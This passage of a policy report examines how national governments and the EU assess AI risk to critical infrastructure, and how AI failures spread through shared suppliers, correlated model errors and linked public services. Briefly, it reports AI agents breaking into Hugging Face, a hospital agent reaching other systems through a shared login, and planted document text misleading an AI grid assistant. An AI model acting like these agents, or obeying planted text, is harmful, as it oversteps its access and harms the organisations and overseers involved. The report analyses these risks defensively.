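The Dutch network wrote more than sixty scenarios on nine themes, including infectious diseases, cyber threats and disruption of vital infrastructure. Experts used five-point scales to score each scenario's likelihood, from very unlikely to very likely, and its impact, from limited to catastrophic. They judged impact by the harm to six national interests, such as physical safety, the economy, and social and political stability.

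An attack on a cloud provider was among the nine scenarios with the highest combined likelihood and impact. The others included a pandemic, a hurricane in the Caribbean part of the kingdom, and problems with fossil fuel imports. This is some evidence that the failure of one digital supplier can rank with much more familiar emergencies on an ordinary risk matrix, although the scenario involves an attacker rather than an AI fault.

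The network was less sure about what would happen after a cyber attack, because the knock-on effects were sometimes hard to predict. It attributed some of this unpredictability to the strong dependence between vital services and digital systems, especially electricity and telecommunications. It therefore advised governments to consider the risks as parts of one complex system. This advice doesn't show officials how to adjust the impact score of the cloud attack.

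The Dutch approach separates analysis from political choice more clearly than the British one, where the department responsible for a risk also estimates its score. In the Netherlands, the network's members score the risks, and the government decides whether to concentrate on the most likely threats, the most damaging ones or those that are both. This should make departments less tempted to play down risks they would have to pay for, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for the failure of a shared model.

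The main weakness of the Dutch assessment for this purpose is its age. Experts scored the scenarios in January and February 2022, months before ChatGPT made AI chatbots widely known. But the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* confirms that the 2022 assessment and the national security strategy based on it, which runs to 2029, remain the framework for the whole government.

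Clingendael, a Dutch research institute in the analysts' network, published three scenarios in November 2025 to help officials imagine how AI could threaten national security. The government can use them in its next assessment, but ministers cannot compare an AI scenario with a flood or the cloud attack until experts score it on the same scales.

### Ireland and the problem of shared ownership

Ireland has two national risk assessments with the same name, as the OECD's *Country case study Ireland* notes. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, assesses strategic risks every year and lists AI as one of five risks under technology, alongside energy security, digital exclusion, cyber security and data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Department of Defence assesses national security and preparedness for emergencies every three years.

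The country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also studied parts of the problem. Its *National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) reports a growing likelihood of cascading effects across energy, transport, healthcare and finance. A separate NCSC assessment (2026) covers the cyber security risks of using AI in the public sector.

Ireland has recognised AI as a strategic risk, examined its use in public bodies and warned of cascades between sectors. Someone still has to combine these findings into a scenario in which one model fails in several services. The OECD's work on emerging critical risks suggests why this may be difficult. Such risks cross borders, are highly uncertain and affect whole systems, a description that fits a widely shared AI model fairly well.

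The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compares Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States. The researchers studied documents, sent an online questionnaire and interviewed officials. They then rated each country on seven steps, from spotting a new risk to putting recommendations into practice, on a five-level scale from "nascent" to "pioneering".

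Ireland was good at identifying risks. It consulted the public, outside experts and many parts of government. But it assigned each risk to a lead department and had no standard procedure for coordinating on emerging risks that affected several departments. It also had no dedicated institution for identifying risks systematically and no regular exercises for emerging ones. In the invented case, it might be nobody's job in Ireland to check whether the three departments used the same model.

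Israel's National Emergency Management Authority combines the threat assessments of different agencies into one document, which binds every ministry once the cabinet approves it. Ministries must also plan for risks outside their formal responsibilities. A benefits ministry, for example, would have to plan for the failure of an AI model even if another ministry owned the contract. The OECD rated Israel at the second-highest level or above on most steps, although it still had trouble matching recommendations with money and plans.

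South Korea set up a centre to identify new risks after the deadly crowd crush in Itaewon, Seoul, in 2022. The centre searches large datasets for signs of emerging hazards, and a committee that meets twice a year evaluates and classifies them. This six-month cycle is an advantage for assessing AI, because AI capabilities can change considerably between editions of the Swiss or Dutch assessment. However, the OECD found that Korea needed to link its emergency exercises more closely to this work.

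One US official told the OECD that leaders may not want to take responsibility for a new risk without the resources to deal with it. A government that names an owner for shared AI failures but provides no staff or budget may achieve little.

The OECD's study supports the case for central coordination, but it covers only four countries and assesses their procedures rather than how well they handled an emergency. Israel's security situation also gives its ministries an unusually strong reason to prepare together. The OECD notes that more case studies are needed before the findings can be applied widely.

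### The same hazard gets different scores

Governments also disagree about hazards they understand much better than AI. CSS's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assess electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. CSS found noteworthy differences in the assessed likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these hazards is correlated.

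Some of the differences may reflect how vulnerable each country is, since a country with many elderly people is more vulnerable to a pandemic and one with spare power stations is less vulnerable to an electricity shortage. But countries also choose different scenarios and methods.

How a country rates the risk of a power cut can depend heavily on the scenario it assesses. The Swiss estimate of once in 30 years gives a probability of 1 − (29/30)⁵, or about 16%, over five years. That would be a likelihood of 4 out of 5 on the UK's scale, but the UK rates a national power outage as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact. The Swiss scenario lasts two to four days and affects several cantons, while the British one covers the whole country. The two governments could therefore put power cuts in different parts of the matrix even if they agreed completely about the reliability of electricity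 grids.

Scores can also change within one country when officials revise a scenario. After BABS replaced the hardware fault in its mobile network scenario with a software error, the estimated damage fell, partly because the new fault would interrupt fewer services and partly because Switzerland now has many more emergency meeting points, where people can get help. Comparing the 2020 and 2025 scores alone therefore doesn't show how much safer the country has become.

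The estimated likelihood of a nuclear accident changed for another reason. The Swiss nuclear regulator improved its calculation by adding the risk from reactors that are not producing power, for example during maintenance, when some safety systems may be unavailable. The estimate is now about one accident in 830,000 years across all Swiss plants. The change does not mean that the reactors became more dangerous.

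AI scores would probably vary at least as much. Officials have decades of experience with power cuts but very little with the failure of a model used across government. One country might score an outage that lasts an afternoon, while another scores an error that goes unnoticed for eight months. The scores would be easier to compare if governments also published their assumptions about how many services are affected, how long the failure lasts and what backup is available.

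### What EU law requires

A 2013 EU decision on civil protection requires member states to carry out national risk assessments and review them at least every three years. According to the OECD, this decision is the legal basis for the Irish Department of Defence's assessment. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, does its own analysis under national law.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which the EU adopted in December 2022, deals more directly with links between sectors. It covers eleven sectors, including energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and public administration. Governments had until 17 January 2026 to assess the risks to essential services in these sectors, and must do so again at least every four years. They have to consider how much the sectors depend on one another and how a serious disruption in one could affect the rest.

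The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive legally requires member governments to look for risks that could cascade from one sector to another. Within three months of each risk assessment, they must send the European Commission information about the risks they found in each sector, but they do not have to publish it. They had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service.

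Once notified, those organisations have nine months to assess their own risks, including their dependence on other sectors. A hospital group notified in August 2026 would have until May 2027. By late 2026, the deadlines for the national stage had passed, but many operators could still be working on their own assessments.

The directive would cover much, but not all, of the invented case. Hospitals belong to the health sector, and a benefits department can fall under public administration. An emergency control room run by the police might be outside the directive, which excludes public bodies that work in public security or law enforcement.

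The AI supplier is harder to assign to a sector, because the directive's list of digital infrastructure includes cloud companies and data centres but not the developers of AI models. If the model stopped because a cloud company's servers failed, officials could trace the problem to the digital infrastructure sector. If the servers worked normally but the model gave wrong answers, an assessment that considered only dependence between the listed sectors could miss that the affected sectors share a supplier.

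Governments could close this gap without a new law. The directive already requires them to consider accidents and risks that cross sectors, so they could ask every critical organisation which AI models it uses.

In the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the EU promised a further assessment of risks and threats across the whole union. The differences that CSS found are a good reason not to simply average national scores for this assessment. Two countries might score the same hazard differently because they had imagined different events, and the average would not describe either event.

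An EU-wide assessment could show how many countries rely on the same AI provider, which national assessments cannot. If ten governments used one model, a faulty update could disrupt all of them on the same day. A country that had planned to borrow staff or equipment from its neighbours might then be unable to, because they would be processing their own cases by hand.

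## How the United States assesses AI sector by sector

The US government has assessed AI one sector at a time. It divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and health care, and assigns a lead agency to each. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives the agencies guidance and is responsible for combining their findings. In January 2024 the agencies submitted 17 AI risk assessments, none of which fully evaluated the level of risk.

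### Lead agencies and the 2023 AI order

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the lead agencies for the 16 sectors, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security leads or shares the lead in ten sectors, mostly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also coordinates work across all 16.

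The hypothetical case of three services using one model would probably involve four of these sectors. Hospitals come under the health department, and emergency control rooms come under DHS. A benefits office would fall under government facilities, which DHS shares with the General Services Administration. The model's developer would fall under information technology, another DHS sector. DHS is therefore better placed than any other department to notice that the services share a supplier.

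In October 2023 President Biden ordered the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. CISA gave them a template and three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. A faulty update would fit the third category, so the US assessments had a category for accidental AI failures, while the UK's public register still has none.

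### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examines all 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, a subsector of government facilities. GAO drew six basic tasks from federal guidance and checked how fully each assessment addressed them.

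| Task | How many of the 17 did it |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | None fully, 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk from likelihood and impact together | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
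| Match those measures to particular risks | None fully, 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The assessments' main gap was the likelihood of harm, which only one of them estimated. Most of the others described threats, weaknesses and possible harm.

An agency cannot rank its risks without estimating how likely each one is. If the Swiss had judged by damage alone, they would have ranked a severe earthquake far above a power cut, even though the earthquake is the smaller risk because it is so much rarer.

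The same gap made it harder to match remedies to risks. Agencies had many remedies, such as backup systems and kill switches for compromised AI, but no measure of which risks most needed them. One assessment referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any.

Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the rapid changes in AI and the lack of data on how their sectors used it. The template was also at fault, because DHS had not included likelihood, a level of risk or a link between remedies and risks. Most agencies followed the template, so this omission caused the same gap in almost every sector's assessment.

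GAO's audit checked only whether the assessments contained the right elements, so a poor estimate of likelihood could have passed. GAO also withheld which agencies and sectors particular findings referred to because the information could be sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell which sector left out risks altogether or which one estimated likelihood.

CISA officials had a reasonable defence, since a new technology offers few past failures to learn from. But a wide range, like the UK's for digital resilience failure, would at least have shown budget officials where they needed better evidence.

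### A recommendation still open in 2026

GAO made one recommendation, that DHS quickly fix its guidance and template and share them with every lead agency. DHS had already issued a better template in August 2024, in which it asked for threats, consequences, cross-sector risks and some percentages or rankings. GAO found that this template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed with the recommendation and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

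The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, but President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, which removed the annual requirement.

According to GAO, the recommendation was still open in 2026, although the order was no longer in effect, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date from 31 March 2025 to 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy, during which it paused work under National Security Memorandum 22. Biden had issued this memorandum in 2024 to confirm the 16 sectors and CISA's role as national coordinator. DHS did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026, and individual agencies would then need more time to act on it.

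The pause probably affected more than AI. The memorandum required a national infrastructure plan every two years, and CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* describes the sectors' general risk assessments as core inputs to the 2025 edition. That plan was an obvious place to combine the sectors' findings.

### What 17 assessments can show about a cascade

Sector assessments can show where a failure might start and which services would struggle to absorb it. The health department could estimate how often a model will rank urgent referrals as routine, and DHS could estimate how many extra calls a control room can handle. The chance of a cascade also depends on how often the misranked referrals generate enough calls to overwhelm the control room, which was 1 in 10 in the made-up figures used earlier. Neither sector's assessment would provide this figure,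 so someone has to estimate it separately, for instance with a model of how the services depend on each other.

The problem can arise without AI. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in Michigan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The energy department leads on gas and DHS leads on manufacturing. An assessment of the gas network alone could have covered the fire and the shortage but missed the halt in car production.

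AI and infrastructure can also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. A power failure could therefore disable an AI system that grid operators need to restore power. An energy assessment might record the grid's use of AI, and an information technology assessment might record the data centre's use of power, but someone would have to combine the two to see that each system depends on the other.

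Sector assessments should be better at revealing common-cause failures than failures that spread from one sector to another. Listing the uses of AI was the only task that all 17 assessments fully completed. If those lists also named each system's supplier, CISA could compare them and find the models that several sectors relied on. Comparing lists would be much easier than estimating how a failure spreads from hospitals to control rooms.

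CISA compared the sector assessments, and DHS used the results in safety guidelines published in April 2024. Going by GAO's description, the comparison was mainly a survey of what the sectors had in common. Agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS sorted into ten categories such as forecasting and customer service. Sectors had mostly adopted AI for work they had already partly automated, and they consistently expected attackers to use AI to improve their methods. GAO's account includes no estimate of how a failure would pass between sectors and no count of the sectors that shared a supplier.

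CISA has another framework that seems better suited to modeling cascading failures. Soon after its creation in 2018, the agency listed 55 "national critical functions", which cut across the sectors. An analyst can start with a function, such as providing medical care, and trace its dependence on the power supply, the phone network and the software that hospitals use. CISA adopted this approach partly to study cascading effects within and across sectors.

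The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* identifies a mismatch between institutions organised by sector and AI risks that cross sector boundaries. This is a fair description of the US arrangement, but sector agencies have the specialist knowledge needed to analyse these risks, and a central team without that knowledge, such as how hospitals work, would be a poor replacement.

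### The National Risk Register and the 2026 orders

In March 2025, Trump ordered a National Risk Register, which could have listed AI failures alongside other emergencies. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November, to coordinate the register's development. The register's figures were meant to guide federal budgets, intelligence work, and investment by states and companies, and officials would have to revise it at least every four years. In March 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents the order required were not available.

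Even a finished register might leave out a faulty update, because Trump asked for "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, its related systems and its users. That covers a flood at a data centre or an attack on a shared model, but an engineer's mistake is neither natural nor malign. Officials could interpret the phrase broadly, but it gives them no particular reason to look for accidental AI failures.

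The same order could weaken the framework that CISA uses to look across sectors. Trump called the government's lists of functions, including the national critical functions, a "bureaucratic and complicated lens" and gave DHS a year to propose changes. He also told officials to move away from planning for all hazards and to give state and local governments a larger role. A state is poorly placed to discover that hospitals in 30 other states use the same AI model as its own, though it may know its own hospitals better than the federal government does.

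In 2022, Congress separately required DHS to assess, hazard by hazard, threats that could seriously set back human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the work and published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. The report covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Its threshold is far above the failure of hospitals, benefits and emergency calls in one country.

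The 2026 orders have focused on security. APHSA's *key federal updates* (2026), a guide for state and local human services agencies, describes an order of 2 June that directs federal agencies to strengthen cybersecurity and support the secure development of advanced AI. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, a presidential order makes CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up a classified process for testing AI models. Such tests could reveal a dangerous model before hospitals adopt it, but a sector assessment would be needed to show how many hospitals already depend on a given model.

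### Whether AI should be a sector of its own

Some groups want the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, applies four tests that CISA developed for new sectors. A proposed sector should be a coherent group of systems whose disruption would be debilitating, whose risks are poorly managed under existing rules, and which would benefit from government coordination.

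The group's best argument is that many sectors depend on models built by a few companies, so a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it. The group cites a July 2025 incident in which an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. A single hospital or bank could not have judged how widely the attack might spread.

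Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give it a lead agency, which could set security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. AI companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law, although CISA was still consulting on the detailed rule in February 2026.

Officials rejected a similar proposal for space systems. When Biden confirmed the 16 sectors in 2024, senior officials explained that space was so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate sector for it made no sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none with comparable authority. That does not answer the officials' objection about overlap between sectors. AI is at least as widespread as space technology, and the group's proposed AI sector runs from chip factories to the platforms that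 deliver models to customers, so it overlaps heavily with information technology and communications.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also opposes the idea. In GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as a product of critical infrastructure and argues that the critical parts are probably the data centres and communications networks behind it. CISA is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific assets whose loss would do the most harm. This approach would suit an outage caused by a data centre fire much better than a systematic error in an AI model.

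Former officials interviewed for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* expect the critical infrastructure system to cover the leading AI companies eventually, but doubt that creating a new sector is the easiest way to include them. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicts a fight over which agency would lead a new sector, because the commerce and treasury departments have become prominent in AI policy. He notes that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors through the ANCHOR-CI programme. DHS launched the programme in July 2026, more than a year after ending the previous legal framework for confidential talks with infrastructure companies. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk centre and is one of Pendleton's co-authors, warns that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

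The proposed designation also raises a civil liberties objection. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens, and links the designation to that campaign. The risk of surveillance justifies limits on what companies may share, but a list of which hospitals use which model would not need to include information about protesters or patients.

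A new sector would help most with failures that begin at the supplier. Its lead agency could learn that an update was faulty and warn every affected sector the same morning. It would know much less about how long a hospital could sort referrals by hand, so the health department would still have to assess that. Someone would then have to combine the two agencies' findings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation told CyberScoop that CISA should be the lead agency because it already coordinates across government. But the Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from the group that is supposed to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. CISA has also begun recruiting general infrastructure experts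 in place of sector specialists (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists may be quicker to spot a problem that crosses sectors, but they will need specialists in each sector's lead agency to explain, for example, how a model's failure affects a hospital.

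## How an AI failure spreads from one public service to another

Public services can fail together because they share an AI supplier or because their models make the same mistakes. A failure can also spread from one service to another through shared records or connected computer systems. These failures do more damage when staff can no longer do the work by hand.

Ordinary software faults and cyber attacks have already disrupted many services at once, but there is much less evidence about AI failures. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure. Only 23 dealt with failures that spread across systems, partly because such failures are hard to observe.

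*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models that go wrong in the same way. The distinction matters for planning because a backup model protects well against losing a supplier, but much less well against mistakes that both models make.

### A shared supplier goes down

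An outage at a supplier can start with a faulty update, a broken data centre or a cyber attack. Within minutes, it can reach every service that uses the supplier, and it lasts until the supplier repairs the fault or the services switch to an alternative.

The best-documented example is an ordinary software fault. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, released a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still temporarily shut down 911 emergency services in several US states and forced major hospitals to cancel surgery.

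Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct cost to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) and Claims Journal (2024) give the company's figures for the sectors that lost most:

| Sector | Companies disrupted | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Health | About 75% | $1.94 billion |
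| Banking | About 75% | $1.15 billion |
| Airlines | All | $0.86 billion |
| Whole Fortune 500 | About 25% | $5.4 billion |

Parametrix estimated that health companies and banks bore 57% of the Fortune 500's losses from the outage but earned only 20% of the revenue. The average loss was $143 million for an airline and $6 million for a manufacturer. An impact score for this kind of outage would therefore depend heavily on which sectors the assessors included. Parametrix has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurance against digital outages, but its estimate leaves out knock-on losses beyond the Fortune 500.

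We know more about hospitals because researchers were already scanning their internet services for signs of ransomware. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The researchers could detect that a system had stopped responding, but not whether any patients were harmed.

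Recovery was slow because engineers had to reach each affected computer in person. A supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers could probably reverse a bad update much faster, because it would have to do so only once. Parametrix found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered sooner than those that relied on physical computers.

The outage was mainly a common-cause failure, and a mix of suppliers limited it. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, which helps explain why software companies, many of which use Linux, were among the least affected. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* describes the effects as sporadic even within a single industry.

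Central purchasing can make many government agencies depend on the same supplier. GovCIO Media's *CrowdStrike Outage Puts Spotlight on Cyber Resiliency, Continuous Assessments* reports that CrowdStrike supplied security technology to US civilian agencies through a single CISA programme. Buying centrally may get each agency better protection than it could afford alone, but a fault in the shared product can affect all of them.

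Cloud companies are another shared dependency. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including the online services of HMRC, the UK's tax authority. Two AI models from different companies could fail together if both ran on the same cloud, so a department choosing a backup model also needs to know which cloud it runs on.

### A government stops using a supplier

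A service can also lose a model that works well. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

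The dispute spread beyond the military when the government told other federal agencies to cut ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). An agency with no role in weapons or surveillance could therefore have lost access to the company's model too.

In August a federal judge in California blocked these wider measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1, under a different law, that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

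The rulings were about whether the government could drop Anthropic, so they do not show how well agencies coped without Claude. The 180-day deadline gave the department far more time than a sudden outage would. Departments can use a period like this to test a replacement on their own cases, if they know where they use the old model. A risk owner who considers only technical faults would miss this kind of loss.

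### Several services make the same mistake

If hospitals, benefits offices and control rooms use the same model, a flaw in it can affect all three from the first day. For example, the model might misread dates written in a particular format, and treat old symptoms as new and current claims as expired. The mistakes continue until someone compares the model's decisions with what happened.

Using a different model in each service would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

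In the leaderboard data, models from the same company made slightly more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when seven models made simulated trading decisions. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. That result comes from only 21 pairs of models, so it is weaker evidence than the leaderboard data.

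Taking a vote among models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a benefits office could not reliably tell which model was right.

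AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

Even a large pool of models can all fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). No method of choosing between the models' answers could have solved those 17. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems, so testing backup models in pairs can understate the chance that they all fail.

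### What a second model is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how the chance of a shared mistake depends on two things: how often each model is wrong and how closely their errors are correlated. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

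In tests of 15 models whose parameters are publicly available, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. These figures come from one method of reading each model's internal activity as it judged false claims. Suppose that the same correlations applied to referrals, and that each model got 10% of urgent referrals wrong:

- With unrelated errors, both models would miss 1% of urgent referrals.
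- With two models from the same family, both would miss 4.2%.
- With models from different families, both would miss 3.3%.
- With models from the same family that were each wrong only 5% of the time, both would miss 2.0%.

Halving the error rate would therefore help more than switching to another model family. In the actual tests, two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

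A backup can still be worth having, even if it sometimes fails at the same time as the main system. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write many versions of a program that decides whether to authorise a missile launch, using different models and programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a first check on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected if their failures had been independent. But taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 per version to 131 per trio, and 68% of the trios had none.

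Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Benefit rules could easily cause the same problem. If the rules do not make clear whether irregular overtime counts as income, two models may well make the same error, and clarifying the rules would then help more than adding a third model.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that these measurements of excess agreement depend on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they choose. A badly worded question could mislead almost anyone, so when models agree on a wrong answer, the cause is not always a weakness specific to AI.

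The same problem makes it hard to judge the effects on people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each employer had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But some applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared mistakes may not account for all of that 20%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of such exclusion.

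Although none of these experiments measured a live public service, they give departments good reason to plan separately for outages and mistakes. A second model on a different cloud could keep processing referrals during an outage. To catch mistakes that both models make, a hospital would also need doctors to check a random sample of referrals, including those both models rated as routine.

A department could catch some of an AI model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A hospital could ask its model whether a patient needs to be seen this week and, separately, whether the patient can safely wait a month. This check would miss a model that gets both questions wrong.

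### A mistake passes from one service to the next

Suppose a hospital's model summarises a patient's notes and records that she can walk 200 metres, when her doctor wrote 20. The benefits department's model reads the summary and rejects her disability claim. The council then refuses her a parking permit because she does not receive the benefit. Only the hospital's model made a mistake, but three public bodies now have errors in their records.

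This is a true cascade, and it can take minutes if the systems exchange data automatically, or months if each step waits for a form. To stop it, someone has to check the original record, and the hospital has to tell everyone who received the summary, because correcting its own file would not automatically reverse the other two decisions.

Thapa and colleagues describe a similar path in an illustrative scenario about an electricity grid. An attacker plants false information in a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems and delays the repair.

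A second AI system might not be a reliable check when data passes between services. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade other models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The benefits department would get a more independent check by asking the patient whether the summary was correct.

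### An attacker or agent moves between systems

An intruder can start with a stolen password, a compromised update or malicious instructions hidden in a document, then use shared accounts and software to get into other organisations. In the SolarWinds attack, which GAO compares with the CrowdStrike outage, attackers breached several federal agencies by compromising a network management program that many agencies used.

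An AI agent working for a hospital could follow similar paths without an attacker, for example if the benefits system accepted its hospital login. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that such incidents can be sudden, although Hugging Face is not a public service.

Published research is lagging behind events. Thapa and colleagues found stronger evidence for AI that assists attackers than for AI that compromises infrastructure entirely on its own, but their literature search ended in January 2026, six months before the break-in.

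They recommend giving AI systems narrow permissions, isolating them from other systems and requiring human approval for important actions. In the invented case, the hospital's agent would have its own login, which would not work in the benefits system and which an administrator could cancel immediately. This should limit the damage whether an attacker or the agent itself causes it. Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent makes hundreds of requests an hour and staff begin approving them unread.

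### Staff can no longer do the work by hand

Public services start losing manual skills long before an outage, as experienced staff leave and new staff learn only the automated process, and nobody may notice the loss until the system stops. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026), a joint report by two UN bodies and the French university Sciences Po, warns that many sectors have lost their manual alternatives or no longer test them. In its scenario of a severe solar storm, hospital staff trained only on electronic records cannot find patient information. The report calls its scenarios illustrative, so they do not show how often this would happen.

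Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for the manual procedures they use during IT failures, and that studies have linked these procedures to more medical errors. We have much less evidence about AI failures, because most public services have used advanced models only briefly and many still employ people who remember the old process.

A lack of trained staff becomes much more serious in a longer outage. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals forced onto manual procedures by a successful cyber attack use them for more than 24 days on average. If a model that sorts 1,000 referrals a day fails and the remaining staff can sort only 400, 600 patients will be waiting for someone to read their referral after one day, and 14,400 after 24 days.

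The staff shortage can spread too. A hospital that borrows clerks from the benefits office to clear its referrals will slow down benefit claims, even if the benefits model is working. If both models have failed, neither service has clerks to lend.

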